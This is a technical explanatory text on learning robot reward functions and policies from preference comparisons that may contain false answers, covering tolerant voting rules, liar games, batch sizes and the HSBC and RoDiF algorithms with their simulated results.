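The table shows this for every opposite pair. For instance, 30° has four votes and 210° has one. When N is odd, the two counts cannot be equal, so exactly one is a majority. So if the candidate set contains the opposite of every candidate, simple majority keeps exactly half of the set, whether the batch has 5 answers or 5,001. The argument also applies to neural networks whose scores change sign when the last layer's weights do.

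After that cut, no opposite pairs remain, so this argument does not limit the second batch, but a different obstacle does. Suppose all answers are true and the difference arrows are equally likely to point in any direction. A candidate δ degrees from the true reward then disagrees, on average, with a share δ/180 of the answers, so a very large batch decided by simple majority leaves the candidates within 90° of the true reward. A second batch of the same kind removes almost nothing more, because all of these candidates agree with more than half of its answers.

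At γ = 0.2, a very large batch of random queries leaves the candidates within 0.2 × 180 = 36° of the truth. With two features, that is an arc of 72°. The learner can narrow this arc by asking only queries on which the remaining candidates disagree. If the boundaries of those queries fall evenly across the arc, a candidate at its edge disagrees with half of the true answers instead of a fifth, and the rule removes it. The second batch leaves only candidates within 0.2 × 72 = 14.4° of the truth. Such queries don't help simple majority in the same way, because with two features every query already splits its remaining half-circle.

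Majority voting suits a batch that asks the same question several times. All the candidates on one side of the boundary then have the same count, and the rule removes the side with fewer votes. This is binary search with each step repeated to guard against wrong answers. It needs a repetitive batch, which the selection methods in the previous section are designed to avoid.

### Rounding in small batches

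The tolerant rule rounds in favour of keeping candidates. In small batches, this can make it much more lenient than γ suggests. These are the thresholds at γ = 0.2:

| Batch size N | Threshold t | False answers tolerated | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
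| 11 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 20% |

With a batch of one query, every candidate meets the threshold of zero votes, so the learner removes nothing however many batches it collects. With a batch of two, it removes only the candidates that disagree with both answers. Five is the smallest batch size that tolerates exactly the intended share of disagreements. Going from five to six queries makes the rule more lenient, because a candidate still needs only four votes but can now receive six.

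Rounding the number of tolerated answers down would avoid the wasted batches of one, but any batch smaller than five would then follow the strict rule. A simpler remedy is to choose N so that γN is a whole number. Xie and colleagues compared batch sizes of 5, 10, 15 and 20. At γ = 0.2, γN is a whole number for all four sizes, so their comparison cannot show the effect of rounding.

### Sensor readings and relaxed intersections

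Engineers use the same rule to locate robots. In set estimation, each sensor reading gives a set of positions consistent with it, and the robot should be in the intersection of these sets. One faulty reading, or outlier, can make the intersection empty or exclude the robot's real position. To handle outliers, Jaulin (2011), in *Set-membership localization with probabilistic errors*, uses the q-relaxed intersection, which contains every point that belongs to all of the sets except at most q. If each answer's set is the candidates it approves, the tolerant rule keeps exactly the q-relaxed intersection with q = ⌈γN⌉.

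Jaulin illustrates the definition with the six intervals [1, 4], [2, 4], [2, 7], [6, 9], [3, 4] and [3, 7]. No number belongs to all six. Allowing one or two exceptions gives [3, 4]. Allowing three gives two separate intervals, [2, 4] and [6, 7], similar to the scattered survivors of the three-vote threshold.

A computer can find these sets without testing every number. It sorts the endpoints of the intervals and moves through them from left to right, adding one to the vote count where an interval starts and subtracting one where it ends. The same method works around the circle of directions when a reward has two features, but not with thousands of weights, because the possible directions no longer lie along a single line or circle.

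Jaulin's method uses the latest m readings at each moment. It keeps the robot's true position if the starting set contains it and no run of m consecutive readings has more than q outliers. In one simulation where the second condition failed, the method allowed for 10 outliers in 50 readings, but Jaulin added a constant error to every measured angle to a landmark. After 10 seconds the set was empty, which exposed the problem. A Kalman filter, the standard probabilistic method, kept reporting small regions that were wrong.

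In another simulation, an underwater robot with a sonar allowed for 60 outliers in 100 readings. At one point there were 61, but the set of possible positions did not become empty, so the robot had no warning that the limit had been exceeded. Its true position happened to remain in the set. As in the robot's first example with a false answer, a non-empty set does not prove that the errors stayed within the limit.

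A limit of 60 wrong answers in 100 would be useless for preference queries. Each answer fits about half of the candidates in a symmetric set, so a rule that tolerated errors in half or more of the batch would keep at least one candidate from every opposite pair. Sonar is different because each distance fits only a small share of the possible positions, so faulty readings seldom support the same wrong place.

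### Twenty questions with a liar

Mathematicians have studied the same problem as a game. One player thinks of an object, and the other has to identify it with yes-or-no questions, some of which may be answered with lies. Pelc's *Searching games with errors* (2002) calls it the Rényi–Ulam game. Alfréd Rényi described a version in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam proposed another in 1976. Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the person answering may lie once or twice.

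Pelc explains that when the player must ask all the questions in one batch, the game is equivalent to designing an error-correcting code. Each candidate θ predicts a string of N answers, which differs from the answers received in N − V(θ) places. This number is called the Hamming distance. If every two candidates' predictions differ in at least 2e + 1 places, the learner can always identify the true candidate despite up to e false answers. The true candidate's predictions differ from the answers received in at most e places, and no other candidate's can, because the two candidates' predictions would then differ from each other in at most 2e places.

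This test can be applied to a batch before anyone answers it. The five queries in the example fail it because the candidates at 0° and 30° differ only on the first query. Only a query with its boundary between those two candidates can separate them. The same boundary line also passes between 180° and 210°, so separating all twelve neighbouring pairs takes six different lines. A batch needs three queries for each line, 18 in total, to guarantee the right candidate despite one false answer.

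Seven questions would be enough if they could be any yes-or-no questions. The mathematics website Theorem of the Day describes a scheme that identifies a number from 0 to 15 from seven answers, at most one of which is a lie. But the scheme needs questions about arbitrary groups of numbers, and with a preference query one can only ask which half of the circle contains the true reward.

A batch can overcome only a limited share of lies, however many questions it contains. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, prove that the limit depends on the rules:

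| Rule for the liar | Limit on the share of lies |
|---|---|
| The share of lies must stay within the limit throughout the game | 1/2 |
| Only the total number of lies matters | 1/3 |
| Only the total matters, and the liar sees all the questions first | 1/4 |

Below the limit, the questioner can always win with a number of questions that grows only logarithmically with the number of objects. Above it, the questioner cannot be sure of winning once there are enough objects.

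The limit of a quarter for a single batch follows from the code argument. Each question splits the candidates into two groups, and it separates the most pairs when the groups are equal. With many candidates, even an equal split separates only slightly more than half of all pairs, so some two candidates must have predictions that differ in no more than about N/2 places across the batch. Since any two candidates need to differ in at least 2e + 1 places, e has to be less than about N/4. When γ is above 0.25, the tolerant rule still keeps the true reward if no more than ⌈γN⌉ answers are false, but no single batch can be guaranteed to isolate it from a large set.

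Restricting the form of the questions increases the number needed. *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) studies comparisons of the form "Is x less than y?". The earlier choice between two room temperatures was a question of this kind. To be sure of finding x among n values in a single batch, the questioner must ask each of the n − 1 possible comparisons at least 2e + 1 times, where e is the number of lies allowed. For a million values and one lie, that is almost three million questions.

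Far fewer questions are needed if the answers arrive one at a time. *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, by Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, shows that log₂ n + E · log₂ log₂ n comparisons, plus a term that does not depend on n, are enough for up to E lies. For a million values and one lie, the first two terms come to about 24. Some forms of batching also require fewer questions. *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel* (Dumitriu and Spencer, 2005) allows the questioner two batches of freely chosen questions and proves that the limit of two batches has an asymptotically negligible effect.

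These results are for the worst case, in which a liar can aim every lie at the most damaging question. Someone who occasionally presses the wrong key does much less harm.

### Separate counts or one running total

After several batches, the learner can apply the threshold to each batch separately or add all the votes together. Xie and colleagues apply it to each batch. They score a candidate 1 for each batch in which it reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, then multiply the scores, so one failure rules a candidate out permanently. A pooled rule instead keeps a candidate if it has at least ⌊(1 − γ)K⌋ votes from all K answers so far.

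With γ = 0.2 and three batches of five, the separate threshold is 4 in each batch and the pooled threshold is 12 out of 15:

| Votes in each batch | Separate counts | Pooled count |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | kept | kept (12) |
| 3, 5, 5 | removed in the first round | kept (13) |
| 3, 4, 4 | removed in the first round | removed (11) |

When γN is a whole number, any candidate that passes every separate test also passes the pooled one, because its votes add up to at least the pooled threshold. Separate counting therefore removes at least as many candidates as pooled counting, whether right or wrong. To keep the true reward, separate counting needs the person's errors to be spread across batches as well as few. If the second row belongs to the true reward, the person gave two false answers out of 15, well within the intended 20%, but separate counting removes that reward because both errors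 fell in the same batch.

Pooling can also undo a mistake. After the first batch in that row, the true reward has three votes out of five and fails the pooled test too. After the second, it has eight out of ten and passes, so a learner that stores all its answers and recalculates the candidate set from the beginning will restore it. However, pooling can keep a wrong candidate in the set for longer. After agreeing with 80 answers in a row, a wrong candidate can disagree with the next 20 and still pass, whereas separate counting would remove it after the first batch with two disagreements.

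Dhagat and colleagues describe a pooled strategy from earlier work by Javed Aslam and Aditi Dhagat. The questioner counts the lies each candidate would imply and, after q questions, drops any candidate that implies more than ⌊rq⌋, where r is the permitted share of lies. The questioner repeats each question until it can drop one half of the remaining candidates, then asks a new one. This works for any r below 1/2 if the liar stays within the limit from the first question onwards. At r = 0.2, the number of comparisons grows no faster than about n^0.32 for n candidates.

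Pelc's survey treats these limits as different games. The first limits lies across the whole game, the second within every run of answers that begins at the start, and the third within every run of a fixed length. Counting lies separately in each batch is closest to the third but slightly less strict. If batches have five answers and each may contain one lie, the last answer of one batch and the first answer of the next can both be false, which would break a limit of one lie in any five consecutive answers.

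Rounding can reverse the comparison between the two methods, so that a candidate survives separate counting but is removed by pooling. With batches of six at γ = 0.2, a candidate needs four votes in each batch, so it can survive five batches with 20 votes out of 30, while pooling requires 24. With batches of one, separate counting never removes a candidate, while pooling 15 answers removes every candidate that disagrees with more than three of them.

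## The hypothesis space batch cutting algorithm

A voting rule is applied to candidates, but a neural network has far too many possible weight settings to list. The networks that Xie and colleagues train have three hidden layers of 256 units each, so even the one for their simplest task has about 134,000 weights. They presented their algorithm, hypothesis space batch cutting (HSBC), at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. It stores every answer instead of the candidate set and, in each round, searches for a few networks that pass the vote in all the batches so far.

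### One round

Each round has four steps:

1. The learner finds an ensemble of 16 networks that pass the vote in every earlier batch. In the first round there are no earlier batches, so it uses networks with random weights.
2. It averages the 16 reward functions and plans behaviour that scores well on the average.
3. It uses the new behaviour to build ten queries on which the ensemble is sufficiently divided, and asks the person about them.
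4. It adds the vote on these ten answers to the conditions that the next ensemble must meet.

The planning in step 2 uses model predictive control. At each moment the controller simulates between 256 and 1,024 random sequences of actions, looking 5 to 25 time steps ahead. It combines the best-scoring sequences into a plan, carries out the first action, and plans again. The controller uses the learned reward directly, so a new ensemble changes the robot's behaviour at once and there is no separate policy to retrain.

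A learner that only chose behaviour that scored well under its current ensemble would see little variety. Xie and colleagues therefore add random noise to half of the action plans early in training and gradually reduce it. In four of their six tasks, the first few batches contain comparisons of random behaviour.

### Turning votes into something a network can learn from

A candidate θ belongs to the set if it reaches the threshold in every batch. With H as the step function from the vote count, this condition is

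∏ H(Vₖ(θ) − ⌊(1 − γ)N⌋ + 0.5) = 1

The product runs over the batches, and Vₖ(θ) is the candidate's vote count in batch k. Vote counts are whole numbers, so subtracting 0.5 from the threshold does not change any result.

Training a network means calculating how a small change in each weight would affect some score, then changing the weights to improve it. That fails here because the product is always exactly 0 or 1. A small change in the weights almost never alters the product, so when a network fails the vote, the calculation doesn't show how to change its weights so that it passes.

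Xie and colleagues replace both kinds of step with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that the Bradley–Terry model also uses. Each answer now gives a soft vote between 0 and 1:

sⱼ(θ) = sig_α(R_θ(Aⱼ) − R_θ(Bⱼ))

The soft votes in a batch go through a second sigmoid:

batch score = sig_β(Σ sⱼ(θ) − ν(1 − γ)N)

The settings α and β control how steep the two curves are, and ν adjusts the threshold. The learner searches for weights that maximize the product of all the batch scores.

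Suppose a batch has ten answers and γ is 0.2, so a candidate needs eight votes. Setting ν to 0.9375 puts the middle of the second curve at 7.5, as in the exact rule. Three invented candidates show how the two counts can differ:

| Candidate's scores for the ten answers | Exact votes | Soft votes |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees clearly with 8, disagrees clearly with 2 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Agrees clearly with 7, disagrees very narrowly with 3 (0.49 each) | 7 | 8.5 |
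| Agrees narrowly with 8 (0.55 each), disagrees clearly with 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The two counts give the same result for the first candidate. The second candidate should fail but has a good soft score, and the third should pass but has a poor one.

The shape of the curves also explains how the learner can ignore false answers in practice. Once a candidate has comfortably more than the required votes, the second curve is nearly flat, so the remaining answers have little effect on training. An answer that the candidate contradicts by a wide margin also has little influence, because it is on a flat part of the first curve. In ordinary Bradley–Terry training, by contrast, the answers that a network contradicts most strongly have the most influence on its weights. The drawback of the soft vote is that a true answer also has little influence if the network starts out strongly contradicting it.

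This matters because the guarantee from the previous section is weak for large networks. It ensures that the true reward stays in the candidate set, but a network with 134,000 weights can usually fit all ten answers in a batch, including false ones, and so get ten votes and stay in the set too. Whether the 16 networks in the ensemble resemble the true reward then depends on where training happens to stop and can only be determined by experiment.

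### Filtering and copying

The soft score can pass a candidate that the exact rule would reject, so the learner checks every trained network against the exact rule and discards those that fail. It then refills the ensemble to 16 by copying survivors and adding a little noise to the copies' weights. It trains the networks in parallel from different starting points to keep the ensemble varied. After the first round, each search starts from the previous ensemble.

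Xie and colleagues do not say what the learner should do if no network survives the filter, which would leave it with nothing to copy. The search may have failed, and a fresh set of starting points might fix that. Or perhaps no candidate passes every vote because some batch contained more false answers than γ allows, and the designer would have to raise γ or drop a batch. The learner has no direct way to distinguish these cases.

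Having very few survivors causes a milder problem. If only one network passes, the ensemble consists of 16 near-copies that agree on almost every query, and the learner may have trouble finding queries that split them 5–11 or more evenly. If two pass and the learner copies them equally, any query on which they differ appears as an 8–8 split, although it reflects only two distinct networks.

### How many queries the theory requires

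For error-free answers and a unanimous vote, Xie and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of queries. Their Theorem 4.2 is about a candidate's error rate, which is the chance that it wrongly predicts the person's true answer to a query drawn at random. Choose a target error rate ε and an acceptable chance of failure δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the surviving candidates have an error rate of at most ε after a number of queries K that satisfies

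K ≤ O(ζ · (d · log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) · log(1/ε))

The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The other two symbols, d and ζ, describe how hard the learning problem is.

The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of queries for which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of answers. The delivery robot's queries at 17° and 105° divide its twelve candidates into four groups of three, one for each pattern of two answers. With two features, candidates cannot produce all eight patterns for any three queries, so d is 2. For linear rewards with n features, d = n.

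The disagreement coefficient, ζ, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how much candidates with low error rates can still disagree. For a given error rate ρ, the candidates with an error rate of at most ρ are divided by some share of the queries, meaning that at least two of them disagree on each of those queries. The coefficient is the largest value, over all ρ, of that share divided by ρ. For two features and queries in random directions, the candidates with an error rate of at most 10% lie within 18° of the true reward on either side. The queries that divide them have boundaries inside that 36° arc. These are 20% of all queries, so the ratio is 2, as it is for any smaller ρ.

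Choosing queries well helps much less when ζ is large. Suppose there are 100 wrong candidates, and each differs from the true reward on a separate 1% of queries. Each has an error rate of 1%, but together their errors cover every query, so ζ is 100. The learner cannot focus on a small region of useful queries because every query tests only one candidate.

The proof, which follows a chapter of Burr Settles's 2012 textbook *Active Learning*, shows that each batch at least halves D, the share of queries on which the remaining candidates disagree.

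1. Every query in the batch comes from the disputed share. If the batch is large enough, a candidate that agrees with all N answers is very unlikely to be wrong on more than 1/(2ζ) of the disputed queries.
2. On the other queries, all candidates give the same answer. The true reward is one of them, so that answer is correct. Each survivor's overall error rate is therefore at most D/(2ζ).
3. By the definition of ζ, candidates with an error rate of at most D/(2ζ) disagree on at most ζ times that share of queries, which is D/2.

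In the two-feature case, where ζ is 2, the first batch leaves only candidates within 45° of the true reward, which have an error rate of at most 1/4. The second leaves only those within 22.5°, and after six batches the error rate is below 1%. The number of batches grows with log(1/ε), so reducing the target error ε from 1% to 0.1% takes about 1.5 times as many queries. A learner that chooses queries at random would need about ten times as many for the same reduction.

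The theorem needs very large batches. The proof sets

N = c · ζ · (d · log ζ + log(1/δ′))

where c is a constant and δ′ is the acceptable chance of failure divided by the number of batches. For neural networks, d usually grows with the number of weights, so these batches would probably need many thousands of queries. The experiments used ten. A large network can fit almost any pattern of ten answers, so agreement with all ten says very little about its error rate. The proof also assumes that queries come from one fixed distribution, while the program generates its own behaviours and changes them as it learns.

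The theorem doesn't cover false answers or the tolerant rule that handles them. The first step of its proof relies on survivors agreeing with every answer, but the tolerant rule lets them disagree with a share γ. If all the answers are true and the batch is very large, survivors can be wrong on about γ of the disputed queries, so the new disputed share is at most ζγD. With ζ = 2 and γ = 0.2, this bound is 40% of the earlier share, which matches the narrowing from 36° to 14.4° in the previous section. The bound guarantees no progress once ζγ reaches 1, which happens under simple majority with ζ = 2, or at γ = 0.2 with ζ = 5. False answers would weaken the bound further.

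### Results on simulated robots

Xie and colleagues tested HSBC on six simulated tasks. Three come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control problems: swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, walking with a two-legged robot, and getting a humanoid to stand up. In two others, a robot hand turns a cube or a bunny-shaped object to a target orientation. In the last, a four-legged Go2 robot stands up on its back legs.

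A program, rather than human participants, answered each query using a hand-written true reward and then flipped a random selection of the answers in each batch. The researchers ran every test five times and used the true reward to score the behaviour that the learned reward functions produced.

The comparison method is modelled on PEBBLE, a preference-learning system from 2021, and trains three networks on all the answers so far with a Bradley–Terry loss. PEBBLE is known to be sensitive to false answers. In an earlier benchmark cited in the slides by Xie and colleagues, a 10% error rate lowered performance by up to 20%.

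The table shows results on the control suite, with standard deviations across runs. Each score is the total true reward over one trial, with a maximum of 200 for Cartpole, 500 for Walker and 300 for Humanoid. The oracle presumably plans with the true reward.

| Task | Method | No false answers | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (oracle 148.6) | Bradley–Terry | 143.3 ± 8.3 | 101.4 ± 39.2 | 52.3 ± 26.8 | 42.8 ± 23.3 |
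| | HSBC | 137.8 ± 7.9 | 137.0 ± 8.5 | 130.7 ± 2.0 | 111.3 ± 16.8 |
| Walker (oracle 472.9) | Bradley–Terry | 444.4 ± 13.4 | 421.2 ± 20.6 | 401.8 ± 37.6 | 277.0 ± 62.3 |
| | HSBC | 459.4 ± 3.9 | 441.4 ± 15.0 | 447.1 ± 14.4 | 417.2 ± 12.3 |
| Humanoid (oracle 210.1) | Bradley–Terry | 107.0 ± 28.6 | 85.6 ± 25.9 | 84.2 ± 15.2 | 69.3 ± 12.0 |
| | HSBC | 134.7 ± 30.5 | 148.0 ± 14.9 | 117.9 ± 19.9 | 106.5 ± 27.0 |

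When 30% of the answers were false, HSBC reached 75% of the oracle's score on Cartpole and the Bradley–Terry learner reached 29%. On Walker, they reached 88% and 59%. When all answers were true, the Bradley–Terry learner did slightly better on Cartpole, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Humanoid was hard for both methods even without false answers.

HSBC's scores fall surprisingly little as errors increase, perhaps partly because the learner received more answers at higher error rates. The listed settings give Cartpole 50 batches when all answers are correct and 80 when 20% are false, and Walker 80 and 120. The Bradley–Terry learner collected its answers in the same way, so the extra answers affect comparisons between error rates more than comparisons between methods.

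The comparison between methods has a different weakness, because it changes two things at once. HSBC averages 16 networks and the Bradley–Terry learner averages three, so some of the difference could come from the larger ensemble. Results from the other three tasks suggest that this is a real concern:

| Task | Oracle | Bradley–Terry, no false answers | HSBC, no false answers | Bradley–Terry, 20% false | HSBC, 20% false |
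|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | −0.14 | −0.28 ± 0.08 | −0.20 ± 0.04 | −0.36 ± 0.13 | −0.24 ± 0.06 |
| Bunny | −0.16 | −0.35 ± 0.09 | −0.22 ± 0.04 | −0.40 ± 0.10 | −0.24 ± 0.03 |
| Go2 | −31 | −62 ± 23 | −44 ± 4 | −101 ± 18 | −76 ± 22 |

These scores are negative because the true rewards add up costs, so values closer to zero are better. The scores for the hand are averages per time step, and the Go2 scores are on a different scale. (One figure caption gives the error rate as 10%, but the figure's own labels, the table of results and the list of settings all give 20%.)

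HSBC did better on all three tasks even when every answer was true, so tolerance of false answers cannot fully explain its advantage. On Go2, false answers lowered the two methods' results by nearly the same amount, 39 points for Bradley–Terry and 32 for HSBC. Both methods also had some help on the hand tasks, where the researchers added a fixed reward for keeping the fingers close to the object.

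All these figures come from the February 2025 preprint by Xie and colleagues, who compare their algorithm there only with the Bradley–Terry learner, which has no defence against false answers. They discuss methods that do, including one that trains a second model to detect and discard suspicious answers, but don't test them. On their project page, they also report results comparable to or better than those of two other methods, PREF-BI and Disagreement Learning, when there are no false answers.

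### Choosing γ and the disagreement threshold

In the main tests on the control suite, the researchers set γ to the actual share of false answers, which nobody would know in practice. On Walker, they also tested γ values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with 20% of the answers false. Performance dropped sharply at γ = 0. That setting requires unanimity, so the rule excluded the true reward and favoured networks that had memorised the errors.

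Setting γ to 0.3 made little difference, so overestimating it seems safer than underestimating it. Xie and colleagues expect a higher γ to require more queries in general, because each cut removes less. One task with a modest overestimate doesn't show how many more queries a higher γ can require.

The earlier finding that selecting queries by disagreement speeds up learning also comes from Walker, and is based on comparing weaker with stronger selection. For an ensemble of 16, the middle threshold of 0.5 requires a split of at least 3–13. Even at a threshold of 0, the program rejects queries on which the ensemble is unanimous, so the test doesn't include queries chosen completely at random.

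### Voting on policies instead of rewards

The same rule can select policies directly, without a separate reward function. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses it to fine-tune diffusion policies. A diffusion policy is a robot control program that turns random numbers into an action through a series of small corrections. It learns from demonstrations and reproduces their variety. If some demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the robot will sometimes go left and sometimes right. Fine-tuning with preferences can make it favour one side.

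RoDiF builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that derives a score from the policy's own probabilities:

score = β · log(p_θ(action) / p_ref(action))

Here p_ref is the probability of the action under the original policy, and p_θ is its probability under the candidate. An action scores highly if fine-tuning has made it more likely. A candidate gets a vote when the preferred action scores at least as high under it as the rejected one. Computing these probabilities is harder for a diffusion policy because each action results from many small corrections. Vatsa and colleagues treat the series of corrections as one decision, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of the corrections.

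People compare whole trajectories, but the score applies to single time steps. Vatsa and colleagues assume that if one trajectory is better than another, each of its steps is better than the corresponding step of the other. A comparison of two T-step trajectories therefore gives T votes, all of which count as false if the person's answer is false. The assumption is crude because two trajectories can start almost identically and differ only later.

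The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = −log sig_α(Σ s(θ) − ν(1 − γ)MT)

The sum covers the soft votes from all M pairs and all T steps, and ν is close to 1. With α = 1, each additional vote lowers the loss by about 1 while the total is well below the threshold. The loss is nearly flat above the threshold, so training does little to fit the remaining answers.

Unlike HSBC, RoDiF asks no new questions. It applies one threshold to a fixed collection of answers, which makes it a pooled rule.

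Vatsa and colleagues justify using a threshold by claiming that the true policy cannot have the most votes if any answer is false. This is correct only if some other candidate agrees with every answer. In the earlier five-answer example, the true reward had the most votes even though one answer was false. For large networks the claim is still a reasonable guide, because a network that fits every answer usually exists.

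### How well RoDiF worked

Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated manipulation tasks. For each, they collected trajectories that showed the preferred behaviour and trajectories that did not, paired every trajectory in the first group with every one in the second, and flipped a random share of the labels. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot behaved in the preferred way:

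| Task | Preferred behaviour | Before fine-tuning | No false answers | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | Pass on the left | 20.3 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Pushing blocks | Red block to red target | 19.6 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 66.1 |
| Sorting blocks | Red before blue | 22.8 | 38.2 | 33.8 | 32.6 |
| Aligning a box | Push from inside | 81.7 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Stacking blocks | Red, blue, green | 26.1 | 51.7 | 42.9 | 41.1 |

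False answers made little difference on most tasks, but sorting and stacking remained difficult even without them. The robot's success rate, which measures whether it completed the task, mostly stayed close to its starting value. It rose from 78% to between 84% and 88% when avoiding obstacles and fell from about 58% to between 53% and 56% when pushing blocks. In the alignment task, the robot succeeded in only 5% of trials before fine-tuning and at most 12% afterwards, so the high figures in the table measure how it pushed the box, which it usually failed to align.

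The dataset probably made false answers easier to overcome because it reused trajectories across many pairs. The obstacle task had 20 trajectories of each kind, which made 400 pairs, and each preferred trajectory appeared in 20 of them. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, a simple majority of those 20 comparisons still identifies a preferred trajectory about 95% of the time. People who compare a fresh pair each time don't provide this repetition.

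RoDiF and standard DPO performed about equally well when all labels were correct, and RoDiF did better as the share of false labels grew. Vatsa and colleagues also compared RoDiF with three other variants of preference optimisation, and its scores in that comparison match those for the obstacle task. These are the percentages of trials with the preferred behaviour:

| Method | No false answers | 20% false | 30% false |
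|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| CPO | 69 | 70 | 71 |
| IPO | 63 | 47 | 58 |
| SimPO | 43 | 9 | 21 |

RoDiF performed best throughout, but CPO's performance didn't drop as label errors increased. RoDiF's lead over CPO shrank from 19 points with correct labels to 13 points with 30% false labels, so the lead doesn't come from handling errors better.

The results also depend on settings that the researchers chose separately for each task. For sorting, aligning and stacking, γ was 0.45 at every error rate. For the other two tasks, they raised γ from 0.3 at 20% false answers to 0.4 at 30%. In a separate test on the obstacle task with 20% false answers, γ had to match or slightly exceed the real error rate, and a value of 0.8 was too lenient to work well. In the same test, α = 1 worked much better than α = 0.1, which makes the soft vote close to a step and left too little gradient for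 training.

Vatsa and colleagues also raised the error rate on the pushing task to as high as 95%. RoDiF kept the preferred behaviour up to about 45%, but above 50% the robot learned the opposite behaviour. For the test with 60% false answers, they set γ to 0.65, so the true policy still met the threshold, but most votes favoured the behaviour that the labels were supposed to discourage.

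## How many false answers a vote can survive

The tolerant rule keeps the true reward as long as no batch contains more than ⌈γN⌉ false answers. But someone who answers falsely 20% of the time may give no false answers in one batch of ten and four in the next, and a single batch over the limit removes the true reward permanently.

### Fixed quotas in the simulated tests

The tests of batch cutting seem to have avoided this problem. Xie and colleagues write that their program flipped "a random selection" of the answers in each batch. With ten answers per batch, error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% correspond to one, two and three flips, and in the main tests on the control suite γ matched the error rate. Every batch therefore probably contained exactly as many false answers as the rule tolerates. Xie and colleagues don't say outright that the number of flips was constant, and they don't appear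 to have released code that would show whether it was.

Now suppose that each answer is false with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance of k false answers in a batch of N is

P(k) = C(N, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of N. For a batch of ten, the chances of zero, one and two false answers are 0.107, 0.268 and 0.302, which add up to 0.678. At γ = 0.2, a batch therefore breaks the limit with probability 0.322. The chance that all 120 batches in the Walker test would have stayed within the limit is 0.678¹²⁰, or about 5 in 10²¹.

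HSBC might still have performed reasonably well, because it only needs networks that resemble the true reward. If three of ten answers are false, a candidate with eight votes must agree with at least one of the three. Averaged over all possible batches, survivors must agree with a minimum of about 0.48 false answers per batch, or 58 of the roughly 240 false answers in 120 batches. If votes had to be unanimous, survivors would have to agree with all 240. A large network can memorise 58 false answers, and only an experiment could show how much that harms its behaviour. A linear reward with two weights can't memorise anything, so the learner would soon have no candidates or only wrong ones.

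Treating false answers as independent is a simplification. A tired or distracted person may give several in a row, which makes bad batches more common than calculated here.

### Leaving a margin

The designer can set γ above the error rate. The next table keeps the error rate at 20%, sets γ to 0.3 and divides 1,200 answers into batches of different sizes:

| Batch size N | Number of batches | False answers tolerated per batch | Chance that one batch breaks the limit | Chance that the true reward survives every batch |
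|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 3 | 12.1% | 2 in 10 million |
| 20 | 60 | 6 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 24 | 15 | 3.1% | 47% |
| 100 | 12 | 30 | 0.6% | 93% |
| 200 | 6 | 60 | 0.03% | 99.8% |

Larger batches help in two ways. There are fewer of them, so fewer chances to fail, and the share of false answers varies less from one batch to the next. Its standard deviation is 12.6 percentage points in a batch of 10 and 4 points in a batch of 100, so a margin of 10 points is small in the first case and comfortable in the second. (Larger batches also have a cost in questions.)

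When γ is no higher than the error rate, larger batches make each vote riskier. If both are 20%, the chance that false answers exceed the limit rises from 32% in a batch of 10 to 44% in a batch of 100, and approaches 50% as batches grow. If γ is below the error rate, a vote on a large enough batch almost always removes the true reward.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound on the risk for any error rate p below γ:

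P(more than γN false answers) ≤ exp(−2N(γ − p)²)

The bound is well above the exact chance that a batch fails. For a batch of 100 with a margin of 0.1, the bound is exp(−2), or 14%, while the exact chance is 0.6%. Multiplying the bound by the number of batches gives an upper limit on the chance that any of them fails. By this method, the designer would need batches of 240 to guarantee at least a 95% chance that the true reward survives all 1,200 answers, but the exact calculation shows that batches of 120 are enough. The bound is still useful for planning because it shows that halving the margin requires about four times as many answers per batch.

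Pooling all the answers avoids most of the problem. A single threshold for 1,200 answers at γ = 0.3 allows 360 false answers, and a person with a 20% error rate gives about 240. Hoeffding's bound on the chance of exceeding 360 is exp(−24), or about 4 in 100 billion. The learner can also recover from an early failure if it recalculates the set from all its answers.

### What a larger γ costs

A wide margin protects the true reward, but it also protects wrong candidates. Suppose a candidate disagrees with a share d of the true answers. When an answer is false, the candidate agrees with it exactly where the candidate itself is wrong. On average, the candidate therefore disagrees with this share of the answers the person actually gives:

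p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + (1 − 2p)d

A large batch keeps the candidate if this share is at most γ, which means

d ≤ (γ − p) / (1 − 2p)

At p = 0.2 and γ = 0.3, the limit is 1/6. For a reward with two features and queries in random directions, the surviving candidates lie within 30° of the true reward, an arc of 60°. If the boundaries of each later batch's queries fall evenly across the remaining arc, each batch shrinks the arc to a third of its width. At γ = 0.45, each later batch removes only a sixth of the remaining arc.

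A smaller margin therefore requires fewer but larger batches. The following table gives the estimated total number of queries for an error rate of 20%. The estimates are based on the number of batches needed to narrow the arc to less than 1° and a batch size, found with Hoeffding's bound, at which the true reward survives all of them with at least 95% probability.

| γ | Share of the arc left by each later batch | Batches | Batch size | Total answers |
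|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/6 | 3 | 819 | 2,457 |
| 0.30 | 1/3 | 5 | 231 | 1,155 |
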